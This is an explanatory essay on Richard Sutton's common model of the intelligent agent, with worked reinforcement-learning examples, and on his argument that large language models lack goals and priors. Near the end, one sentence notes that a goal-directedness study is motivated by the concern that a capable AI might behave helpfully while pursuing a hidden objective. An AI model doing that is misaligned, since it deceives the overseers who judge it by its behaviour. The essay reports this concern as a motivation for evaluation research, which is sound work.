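# Richard Sutton's common model of the intelligent agent and his case that large language models do not fit it

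## What is the common model, and how do its parts work together?

The common model of the intelligent agent is a general outline of a decision maker that acts, observes what follows and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2022) gave the model four internal parts (perception, reactive policy, value function and transition model) and argued that several disciplines already share it under different names. In a September 2025 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he compared the same four parts with large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

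Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from reward which actions to take. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for that work with Andrew Barto, his former doctoral adviser, according to ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the award. In July 2026 he founded Oak Lab. The lab hopes one day to create an agent that can run on 20 watts of power, according to Nichols (2026) in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

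Sutton wrote the 2022 paper as a short extended abstract for the June 2022 meeting of the Multi-disciplinary Conference on Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making. It does not discuss LLMs; its latest version dates from 5 June, and ChatGPT came out in November. Sutton wanted a simple design that people in many fields understand, so that a researcher could explain a new agent by pointing to where it differs. He did not offer the model as the best available design. To keep it general, he left out anything specific to one organism, world or application. *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), from Amii, the Alberta institute where Sutton is scientific adviser, gives an algorithm, a person and a central bank as examples of the decision maker. Sutton also left out ideas on which the fields had not yet agreed, including one of his favourites, the subtasks that an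 agent sets for itself.

### The interface and the goal

The model starts from a loop in which, at each time step, the agent sends an action to its world and the world returns an observation and a reward. The observation can be large (a camera image, a chess position) and usually shows only part of what is going on. The reward is a single number outside the agent's direct control, so the agent can raise it only by acting well. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, a research programme that builds on the common model, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) call the streams of actions, observations and rewards the agent's experience, and they want all its learning to be based on them.

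The agent's goal is to make the sum of its rewards large. Since an agent may go on acting for ever, and an endless sum can be infinite, the usual formula gives later rewards less weight:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the total that the agent tries to maximise from time t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.39, and a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 10. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward. A game that is sure to end needs no discount, so γ can be 1. (The Alberta Plan moves in its later steps to a different measure, the average reward per step, for agents that never stop.)

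An older way to define a goal in AI is to name a state of the world that the agent should reach, such as a finished stack of blocks. Sutton prefers to use sums of rewards, partly because many goals are never finished, such as keeping a room warm for a thermostat or staying fed for an animal. Such goals are easy to write as rewards, for instance a reward of −1 for every minute the room is too cold.

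His other reason is that a goal state doesn't specify how to trade time against uncertainty. Suppose a driver has two routes home. The town road always takes 30 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 90 minutes on the tenth. Both routes reach the goal state, "home", so the goal state doesn't determine which to take. With a reward of −1 per minute, the town road is worth −30 and the motorway averages −27, so the motorway is better. If the 90-minute trips happen on two days in ten, the motorway averages −34 and the town road is better. A designer can still express a goal state as a special case by giving a reward only on arrival.

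The common model takes the reward as given, without specifying where it should come from, and describes what an agent needs to pursue it. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it is perhaps something to do with nuts.

### The four parts

Perception comes first. It combines the latest observation, the last action and the previous subjective state into a new subjective state, which is the agent's running summary of its history. The other three parts work from this summary. It is called "subjective" because it belongs to the agent and may miss or distort parts of the world.

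Sutton requires perception to work recursively: the old summary and the newest events must be enough to produce the new summary, without going back over the whole history. In symbols, with S for the state, A for the action, O for the observation and u for the update,

Sₜ = u(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ).

Perception updates its summary recursively because it has to finish on every step, and an agent that reread its whole past would have a thousand times as much to read at its millionth step as at its thousandth. In chess, for example, the current board is nearly enough of a summary, but a player may castle only if the king and rook have never moved, which the board alone does not show. A recursive summary can record that the king has moved and drop the rest of the game's history. Choosing what to keep is easy for a person who knows the rules of chess, but much harder for a machine that has to work it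 out for itself. Sutton and colleagues call perception perhaps the least well understood of the parts. Their examples of working versions were designed by hand, such as keeping the last four frames of an Atari video game.

The reactive policy takes in the subjective state and outputs an action on every time step. It has to be quick, even if its actions are somewhat worse as a result. Sutton and colleagues explain that an agent that must respond fast needs a time step shorter than the time it would take to find the best action. A good policy can allow for this by choosing actions that gain time, as a chess player makes a safe waiting move before committing to an attack. Perception and the policy are enough to turn observations into actions, so together they can serve as a minimal agent.

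The value function takes in the subjective state and puts out a number, its estimate of the total reward that will follow:

v(s) = the expected value of Gₜ, given that Sₜ = s.

The value function's estimate of future reward depends on both what the world may do and how the agent will act, so the same chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one. Value is easy to confuse with reward, but in chess the value rises and falls throughout the game while the reward stays at zero until the game ends. The value function also has to run on every step, because the agent uses changes in value to judge its latest action.

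The transition model predicts the next subjective state from the current one and a possible action. In the Alberta Plan's version, it also predicts the next reward. The agent can consult it about actions it has not taken and may never take. Unlike the other parts, the model need not keep pace with the world, since the agent can keep acting from its reactive policy while the model runs in the background. Its predictions can also reach well beyond the next moment. Sutton's example for Patel was knowing how to travel from California to Edmonton. The journalist 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that Sutton, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, complained that the industry builds such models as low-level physics simulators. He said it would be better to use them to predict, for example, whether taking a job would make him happy.

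Many researchers would call this fourth part a "world model". Sutton thinks that name would overstate the part's role, because much of an agent's model of the world is in its perception, though his abstract uses the term more loosely and lists "a world model" among the components. Perception works out which patches of an image are one object, what is still behind the door, and whose turn it is before the transition model predicts anything about them. So a system could know a good deal about how the world is and still have a poor transition model, or none. Much of the later disagreement over LLMs depends on whether people use "world model" to mean that knowledge or the transition model.

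Sutton also grants that agents with all four parts fully developed are rare. The Alberta Plan gives some idea why. Methods for learning policies and value functions are fairly good, but Sutton and colleagues describe learning the world model as challenging and underexplored, and they say it remains unclear how to plan effectively and in general. The common model is therefore closer to a specification than to a description of existing machines. A system that lacks one of the parts, or has only a crude version of it, is like most systems reinforcement learning has produced.

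### Learning from one capture

The 2022 paper has little on learning. Sutton describes it only for the reactive policy, and only in general terms. For the value function the standard method is temporal-difference learning, which ACM ranks among the foremost contributions of Sutton and Barto. It depends on a simple property of the sum above: the total from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted total from the next step on. If the agent's estimates are right, they should obey the same relation on average. Where they do not, the agent has an error that it can measure after a single step:

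error = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

V is the agent's current estimate of the value function. The agent then moves the older estimate, V(Sₜ), a fraction of the way towards the newer one. The fraction is called the step size.

Suppose a chess program receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, with no discount. The value of a position is then the program's chance of winning from it. The program rates its position at 0.50, captures a knight, and rates the new position at 0.70. The capture itself earns no reward, so the error is 0 + 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The same positive error also makes the reactive policy a little more likely to choose that capture in similar positions. Sutton used this example when Patel asked how an agent could work towards a reward ten years away, as a company founder does.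 He said the rise in the expected outcome "immediately reinforces the move that led to taking the piece".

The program learned from earlier games, without being told, that knights are worth having, and it can unlearn this. Suppose the capture was a trap, and after the opponent's reply the position looks worth only 0.30. The error is now −0.40, and the estimate for the position just after the capture falls from 0.70 to 0.66. When the same line comes up in the next game, the capture raises the estimate from 0.52 to 0.66, so the error is 0.14 instead of the earlier 0.20. Over many such games, the lower estimate spreads back one position at a time from the opponent's reply, until the capture no longer looks attractive.

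A program could instead wait for the end of the game and move every estimate towards the actual result. That works for chess, but it is slow when episodes are long, and it fails for an agent whose experience isn't divided into episodes, the kind Sutton cares about most.

### Planning one move ahead

The capture example involved only moves that were actually played. Planning lets the agent improve its policy without taking the actions. The transition model predicts the state an action would lead to, the value function rates that state, and the policy shifts towards the actions that lead to the highest-rated states.

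Suppose the chess program is considering two moves. For the first, its transition model predicts a single outcome, a position that the value function rates at 0.60. The second depends on the opponent's reply, with even odds of reaching a position worth 0.90 or one worth 0.10, so the move is worth 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50. The program should adjust its policy to favor the first move, and it can do so before playing either. It can also use these predictions to update its value function. If it had rated the current position at 0.50, the better move's value of 0.60 gives an error of 0.10, and a step size of 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.51. This is the temporal-difference rule again, applied to an imagined move instead of a real one.

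The agent needs both a good transition model and a good value function to choose well. The gamble would become the better choice if the chance of the favourable reply were above 0.625, so a transition model that misjudges the opponent by thirteen percentage points could reverse the decision. A value function that overrates the risky position could also reverse it.

The gain from planning can be large. In a standard demonstration, a program learns its way through a maze of 47 squares. A version that learned only from its real moves needed about 25 trips to find a route close to the best. With five imagined moves after each real one, it needed about five trips, and with fifty, about three. The gain depends on the model staying correct. In another maze, the experimenters opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, and the basic planning program never found it. Its model contained no shortcut, so more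 planning made it less likely to explore. A second version, which received a small bonus in its imagined moves for actions it had not tried for a long time, found the shortcut.

In a full agent, all these parts run at once. On each step, perception updates the state, the policy picks an action and the value function rates how well things are going, while planning uses whatever time is left over. The transition model also learns, from the difference between the state it predicted and the one that followed. Sutton told Patel that it learns from all the sensation the agent receives, of which reward is a small though crucial part. Sutton and colleagues add a constraint they call temporal uniformity, which means that the agent has no special training period and that, if it learns or plans at all, it does so on every step.

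### How a large language model is made and used

An LLM, by contrast, goes through separate phases. In the first, pretraining, developers train a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, on a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, which is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for 0.5. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else that helps it predict the next token. It takes no actions in this phase, and its predictions don't affect the text it is trained on.

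A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better. ACM says ChatGPT was developed in two phases, and that the second used reinforcement learning from human feedback to capture what people expect.

More recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the LLM attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. In one common recipe, the model makes a batch of attempts at the same problem. If four of sixteen attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each failing one 0.25 below it. Training then makes the tokens of the passing attempts more probable and those of the failing attempts less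 probable. In this phase the model produces actions and receives rewards, although the reward often comes only once, at the end of a long attempt.

After training, the developers normally fix an LLM's weights and release it. The model then works from its context, the text currently available to it: instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and its own earlier output. It produces one token at a time, adding each to the context. When an LLM works as an agent, some of its output is commands, for example to run a program or search the web, and the results are added to the context as text. In most current designs, the network goes back over the stored context for every new token, so the computation per token grows with the length of the history. Sutton's recursive perception is meant to avoid this growth.

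The context can greatly change what an LLM does. If a user corrects a mistake, the LLM will usually give better answers for the rest of the conversation. But the weights don't change, so a new conversation starts without the correction unless the user repeats it, the software saves a note and puts it back into the context, or the developers train the model again. Sutton told Patel that in an agent that learns continually, such information "just goes into the weights".

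## Do the disciplines really share this model?

Sutton's rule was to build the model from the intersection of the fields, so ideas that matter in only one field do not qualify. This excludes vision, objects, three-dimensional space, language and other agents. Sutton did not apply the rule strictly. He asks for an argument that an idea is relevant to many of the fields, if not all, and claims "widespread (albeit not universal)" agreement on the four parts. A strict intersection would be much smaller, because engineers often treat perception as given rather than as part of the agent, and classical psychology explained behaviour by links between stimulus and response, which amounts to a policy without a transition model.

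Sutton thinks differences in vocabulary hide much of the agreement. Some of the names below come from his paper, and the rest are the ordinary terms in each field.

| Field | Agent | World | Reward | Value function | Transition model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | organism | environment | reward, primary reinforcer | secondary reinforcer, reward prediction | cognitive map |
| Control theory | controller | plant | cost, with the sign reversed | cost-to-go function | system model, such as a differential equation |
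| Economics | consumer or firm | market | payoff, utility | utility function | expectations about outcomes |
| Neuroscience | animal | environment | reward | predicted reward | map in the hippocampus |
| Reinforcement learning | agent | environment | reward | value function | model |

### Where the match is good

Control theory is the closest fit. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to choose a sequence of actions by working backwards from the end. The cost-to-go of a state, J(s), is the lowest total cost from there onwards, and it obeys

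J(s) = the minimum, over actions a, of c(s, a) + J(s′)

where c(s, a) is the cost of the next step and s′ is the state it leads to. Suppose a driver can reach junction B in 4 minutes or junction C in 2, and home is 3 minutes from B and 7 from C. The cost-to-go is the smaller of 4 + 3 and 2 + 7, so the driver should go through B, although the road to C is shorter. If every cost becomes a negative reward and the minimum becomes a maximum, J turns into the value function of the best policy, with a value of −7 for the driver. The match is exact, but the two fields did not reach it separately. Reinforcement learning took the term "value function" from Bellman's method, as Sutton himself notes.

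The match with neuroscience is harder to explain by borrowing. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that brief changes in the firing of dopamine neurons carry a reward-prediction error, the same quantity as the temporal-difference error. In recordings from monkeys, the neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

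The formula gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discount. Before learning, every estimate is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1. After learning, the signal raises the estimate from 0 to 1, so the signal produces the error of 1. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and missing juice produces 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Sutton still calls this account a hypothesis, though he says it has explained a wide range of puzzling results. Those results are good evidence that some animals learn something like a value function, but they have little bearing on whether animals have a transition model.

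For this part of the model, Sutton turns to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued in 1948 that rats form "cognitive maps". In one experiment behind the idea, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without finding food. When food appeared on the eleventh day, they soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. Learning only by strengthening rewarded responses should have taken many more trips, whereas rats that already knew where each turn led could work out a route as soon as they knew where the food was. But Tolman was arguing against colleagues who explained learning without such maps, so psychology did not share this part of the model for much of its history.

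Each of these cases supports only one or two parts of the model, so they don't show that the fields share the whole arrangement. Even reinforcement learning may not have settled on one. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that their field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent, and they support Sutton's call for one. If they are right, the common model was still a proposal two years after he published it.

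### Utility is not a signal

Economics is the weakest of the five cases. Sutton lists "utility" among the names for reward, and later writes that economists call value functions "utility functions". His model distinguishes reward from value, and utility in standard economic theory is neither of them.

The theory starts from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles are consistent enough, each outcome can be given a number so that the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its average number is higher. Economists call these numbers utilities. The person doesn't receive them and need not calculate them. An economist can also add 100 to the utility of every outcome without changing any predicted choice, but adding a constant to the reward on each step can change which plan is best. If a driver receives −1 for every minute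 on the road, adding 2 to each minute's reward makes it +1, and the driver then gets the most reward by never getting home.

Sutton has a better case in the economics of saving and investment, where models commonly add up discounted utility over time, as reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, also count economics among the disciplines that use a number for the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of buying a solar panel. So economists share some of the mathematics, but an economist who uses it to summarise a person's choices is not claiming that the person contains a value function or that a reward arrives from outside.

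### Can a sum of rewards express every goal?

The common model's notion of a goal draws on a stronger idea, the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004. The hypothesis is that anything people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues looked for exceptions. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. The rewards had to be Markov, meaning they could depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. They found that Alice could not convey some tasks, such as moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

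A smaller case shows why. A robot passes through two rooms in turn and presses a red or a blue button in each. The task is to press different colours, in either order. For red-then-blue to score higher than blue-then-blue, pressing red in the first room must give more reward than pressing blue. For blue-then-red to score higher than red-then-red, the opposite must be true, so no reward for the first room can meet both conditions.

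Such tasks also arise outside purpose-built puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each of many small simulated environments, and in nearly all the settings some tasks had no suitable reward. Adding memory solves the problem in the two-room example. If the state in the second room includes the colour pressed in the first, the designer can reward the other colour.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, then worked out exactly what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the histories it tends to produce are always the preferred ones. Rewards express the goal if they put policies in the same order, and the discount γ may vary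 with the latest observation and action. On this reading, a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles A and B, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third outcome does not change their order.
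- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They are enough to give every history a utility, and the reward for a step could then be the rise in utility it brings. But that reward might depend on everything the agent had ever done. The fifth condition allows rewards that depend only on the latest step:

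u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here u is the utility of a history, h is the rest of the history after step t, and r(t) is the reward for that step. The two-room task breaks the fifth condition, because multiplying a preference by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken it but never reverse it. In the task, red in the first room makes blue better in the second, and blue makes red better, so the first choice reverses the preference.

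Memory does not help with goals that break the earlier conditions. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest fares while keeping its average risk below one accident per million trips. Plan A earns 10 per trip at a risk of 0.5, and plan B earns 20 at a risk of 1.5, so the company must choose A. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the taxis parked half the time under either plan. Plan B's average risk falls to 0.75, which is within the limit, and it still earns twice as much as A, so the company switches to B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar but more abstract example and conclude that such constrained goals do not always fit their account of a goal.

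Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also object to completeness. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared, which is different from being equally good, but a single reward must either rank two outcomes or treat them as equal. The three would keep reward as one language for goals and remain open to others. That seems right, since a limit on average risk is an ordinary engineering requirement and hard to dismiss as irrational.

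Another problem is that people violate these conditions in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, so a person may have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This reply supports the hypothesis about goals, but it helps the common model less, because psychologists and economists also want to describe how people behave.

### Two other outlines

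Other researchers have also proposed a common model. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", later renamed the Common Model of Cognition. They drew it from cognitive architectures such as ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, which are general designs for programs that think in a humanlike way.

*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Common Model works. Perception feeds a working memory, which holds the agent's current situation and goals. On each cycle, a procedural memory of skills selects one action based on the contents of working memory. A declarative memory supplies facts on request. Working memory roughly corresponds to Sutton's subjective state, and procedural memory to his reactive policy. Sutton's model has no separate store of facts.

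Reward is much less central in the Common Model of Cognition than in Sutton's model. According to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025), reinforcement learning is one of two ways procedural memory learns. Working memory holds the goal, and estimates of usefulness are labels on items in memory, with no separate value function. There is also no module for the transition model. Laird and colleagues propose that working memory should also hold imagined states, marked so that the agent doesn't confuse them with reality. Soar and Sigma can already do this. For example, a chess program that cannot choose a move tries the options on internal copies of the position and compares the results. ACT-R has no built-in way to do this.

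The computer scientist Yann LeCun's design is closer to Sutton's. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposes a perception module, an actor that suggests sequences of actions, a world model that predicts their results and a critic that predicts future costs. These correspond to Sutton's four parts, with the critic as a value function for costs. LeCun's world model does more than Sutton's transition model, because it also fills in what perception has missed. LeCun adds a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the other modules for each task. The design was a proposal, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to train the critic and build the configurator among the open problems.

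The main disagreement is over reward. LeCun rejects external rewards and puts a fixed "intrinsic cost" inside the agent, to represent things like pain and hunger. Part of this disagreement is only about where to draw the agent's boundary. Sutton places reward in the world because the agent cannot directly control it, and LeCun's agent cannot alter its intrinsic cost either. But Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that their agent has access to its cost function and can calculate, without acting, how a change in its plan would change the cost. An agent that only receives rewards must first learn to predict them, as the Alberta Plan's transition model does.

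All three outlines have perception, a summary of the present situation and a way to choose actions. They differ most over reward and prediction, which Sutton's criticism of LLMs depends on. Laird and colleagues also claim a consensus, but theirs is among people who study humanlike minds, so their list is different.

### What Sutton left out and later added

Sutton admits that the common model has no explicit place for predictions of anything except reward, or for exploration, curiosity and intrinsic motivation. His rule explains these omissions, but an agent sometimes needs what the model leaves out. The planning program had a policy, a value function and a transition model, but it never found the new shortcut in its maze because it had nothing that encouraged exploration.

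The Alberta Plan, published later in 2022, fills some of the gaps. Sutton and colleagues allow the agent several policies, each with its own value function, and some of these may maximise quantities other than reward. They also let the transition model work with options. An option is a policy with a stopping condition, such as "walk until you reach the door". With options, the agent can predict the result of the whole walk without simulating each step. The plan has twelve steps, which introduce exploration at step nine and a complete prototype called Oak at step eleven.

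In 2025 Sutton presented that design as the OaK architecture, short for Options and Knowledge. Subtasks, which he had left out of the common model, are central to it. The agent picks out features of its experience, sets itself the task of bringing each one about, learns an option that does so, learns a model of where the option leads, and plans with these models. The agreement he found between disciplines does not extend to these additions. Sutton and his colleagues describe their view of AI as "contrary to current practice", which often relies on prepared training sets and separate periods of learning.

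Even if the disciplines fully agreed on the four parts, that would show only that the parts are useful for describing and building decision makers, not that intelligence requires them. An agent can act with just perception and a policy, and if the policy is very good, it might not need planning in many situations. The closest thing to an argument for necessity is a remark by Bowling and colleagues that, if the reward hypothesis is true, any system able to achieve every kind of goal must at least implicitly maximise reward. But an observer could describe a system's behaviour as maximising a reward even if the system received no such signal and had no value function or transition model. To show that an LLM lacks intelligence, Sutton therefore has to show both that it doesn't match his diagram and that the missing parts leave it unable to do something that matters.

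## Does an LLM have a goal?

In the interview Patel released on 26 September 2025, Sutton made his case against LLMs in the first 13 minutes, arguing from goals and from prediction without mentioning the common model. He named the model's four parts only about 32 minutes in, after Patel asked how an agent could learn a whole job, including the clients' tastes and how the company works, from a signal as limited as reward. He used them to explain how an agent also learns from its other sensations. The argument about goals therefore doesn't depend on the four-part model, and a reader could accept either one without the other.

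Put in logical order, which differs a little from the order of the conversation, the argument about goals is this:

1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition Sutton takes from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. A system without goals merely behaves.
2. An LLM learns to predict the next token. Its predictions don't change which tokens arrive, so predicting them is not a goal.
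3. Without a goal, nothing makes one output better than another, so there is no right thing to say.
4. If there is no right thing to say, there is no ground truth, meaning nothing against which the system could check what it has learned.
5. A prior is a first belief about the truth, which later evidence corrects. Without ground truth, pretraining cannot supply one.

The conclusion matters because Patel had just described the industry's plan in those terms. Pretraining would give a model reasonable ways to approach problems, and the model would then learn from experience.

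### What pretraining lacks

Patel answered in the interview that LLMs do have a goal, which is next-token prediction. A week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) gave a better version of this reply. He argued that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the network guesses a token and is rewarded according to how good the guess was.

Pretraining closely resembles learning from reward. If a network picks a token at random according to its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 when the token matches the text, its expected reward is p, the probability it gave to the correct token. Pretraining lowers the penalty −log p, which also raises p. But the slope of p is p times the slope of log p, so when the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.001, the reward-based version learns a thousand times more slowly. It gets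 no reward until it picks the correct token by chance, whereas pretraining uses the correct token from the text every time.

But Sutton's objection still holds, because rewarding the network for guessing well gives it no influence over the text. He is also right that the network is trained to predict what somebody wrote, which may be false. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* imagined replacing everything in the training data about the origin of life with plausible but wrong theories, and expected the LLM to repeat them. In practice, people check much of what they write against the world, so a network that predicts their text well will often be right about the world too.

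The argument goes wrong when it draws conclusions about the finished system from the training method. When a pretrained network runs as an agent, the tokens it produces do affect what it reads next. Another commenter in the same discussion noted that the goals in McCarthy's definition need not be the agent's own, since an intelligent servant could pursue someone else's. Sutton can hardly object to goals set by others, because in the common model the reward comes from outside the agent.

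### What reinforcement learning adds

Patel's main reply is that LLMs are now also trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining. He argues that this later training has a goal and a way to check the result, and that pretraining makes it possible.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a clean test of this. The company took a pretrained network, skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. It rewarded the network for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, but not for any particular way of reasoning. At each of 10,400 training steps, the network made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its average score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Brief analysis of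 DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the figure that circulated early that year, 71.0%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples of doing so.

Before it had received any reward, the network got 15.6% of answers right by a standard that pretraining never applied. This is a problem for Sutton because the network's answers were beliefs that a later test could confirm or correct, which is what he asks of a prior.

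The rise also depended on that starting point. DeepSeek's method only compares attempts within a batch, so when all 16 fail, the network learns nothing about which answers work. A network that solves a problem in 15% of its attempts will succeed at least once in about 93% of batches, but one that solves it once in a million attempts will do so in only about one batch in 62,500. Patel says nobody yet knows how to train a model from scratch to do olympiad mathematics by reward alone, and these odds explain much of the difficulty.

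Sutton could reply that the reward merely brings out what people had already put in. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for that. The researchers gave base networks and their reward-trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. The reward-trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base networks solved more with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base network with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when the researchers read the reasoning behind the 25 hardest questions that a base network had solved on another test, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

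An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base network solves one problem in 5% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training raises its success rate on the first problem to 60% but lowers it on the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base network will almost certainly solve both, while the trained network will solve only the first.

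This supports Sutton's view that the knowledge in these models comes from people, but it weakens his claim about priors, because the pretrained network already contained the correct solutions that reward later selected. It also doesn't show that the trained networks lack a goal, since giving up variety to collect reward more reliably is what one would expect of a system with a goal.

The result's scope is less clear. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small open models, and they suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might do better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with them, arguing that a planned progression of training problems (a curriculum) can take a model beyond its base network.

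### Goals in training and goals in use

After an LLM is released, it no longer receives a numerical reward for how well it is doing. Its goal is then the task a user types, which is a piece of text in the context.

Some developers also use a value function during training but normally leave it out of the product. Their method, called PPO, uses a second network to estimate values, as Yue and colleagues explain, which helps the training procedure judge an answer part by part. DeepSeek's method has no value network even in training and uses the batch average instead. Every token in an attempt then gets the same credit, so a sound opening step in a failed attempt becomes less likely, along with the mistake that ruined it. Patel estimates that an LLM learns about one bit from such an episode, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

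A released model can still judge its own work in words. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write "wait" and go back over a step, and if such remarks tend to come where an answer is going wrong, they partly serve as a value function. But Sutton's model requires a separate part that runs on every step, and these remarks don't meet that requirement.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) examines how strongly a goal that is only text directs what a model does. It defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards the goal it has been given, which separates motivation from skill. For example, if a model's separate skills would be enough to score 80 on a task that combines them, but it scores 60, the missing 20 points count against its goal-directedness. Across four tasks, most of the tested models from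 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed.

"Not fully" is a weaker claim than Sutton's "no goal", since the result treats having a goal as a matter of degree. The result may also be out of date for the agents of late 2026, which often finish software tasks that would take a person a day. A successor, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), examines the network's internals as well as its behaviour. It is motivated by the concern that a capable system might behave helpfully while pursuing some other objective, in which case good performance would reveal little about which goal it has.

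### Why Sutton sets mathematics apart

Sutton made a partial exception for mathematics in the interview. When Patel pointed out that LLMs had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, and that developers do "in some way" give it that goal. He said mathematics is different because it is computation, much like ordinary planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

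He explained this more fully in August 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast with the co-founder of his new lab. A Go program has the rules for how moves work, and the permitted operations in mathematics are also known. Lean, a program that checks proofs, shows how each step changes the state of the proof. He thinks the field still lacks an agent that learns a model of its world and then plans with it.

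That reason concerns the transition model, not goals. A developer can reward a robot for staying upright or a sales agent for its revenue just as definitely as a prover for its proof. Outside mathematics, predicting what an action will lead to is harder than defining a goal. By making the exception, Sutton gives up the general claim that LLMs cannot have goals, and his case then rests mainly on prediction.

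His later statements fit this narrower claim. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk recorded in mid-2026, Sutton described discovery as three steps: generate variations, evaluate them and keep the best. He said ordinary generative AI produces variations but cannot evaluate its output as it runs, so its output may be novel or good but never both. He exempted systems with a clear objective, among them the theorem prover AlphaProof and the coding agent Claude Code, and agreed that developers have turned some language models into more than generative AI. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, nobody knows how far such evaluation will extend beyond games, code and other tasks that are easy to check. But when Sutton lectured at MIT that May, the student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported that he considers LLMs a "dead end" for superintelligence.

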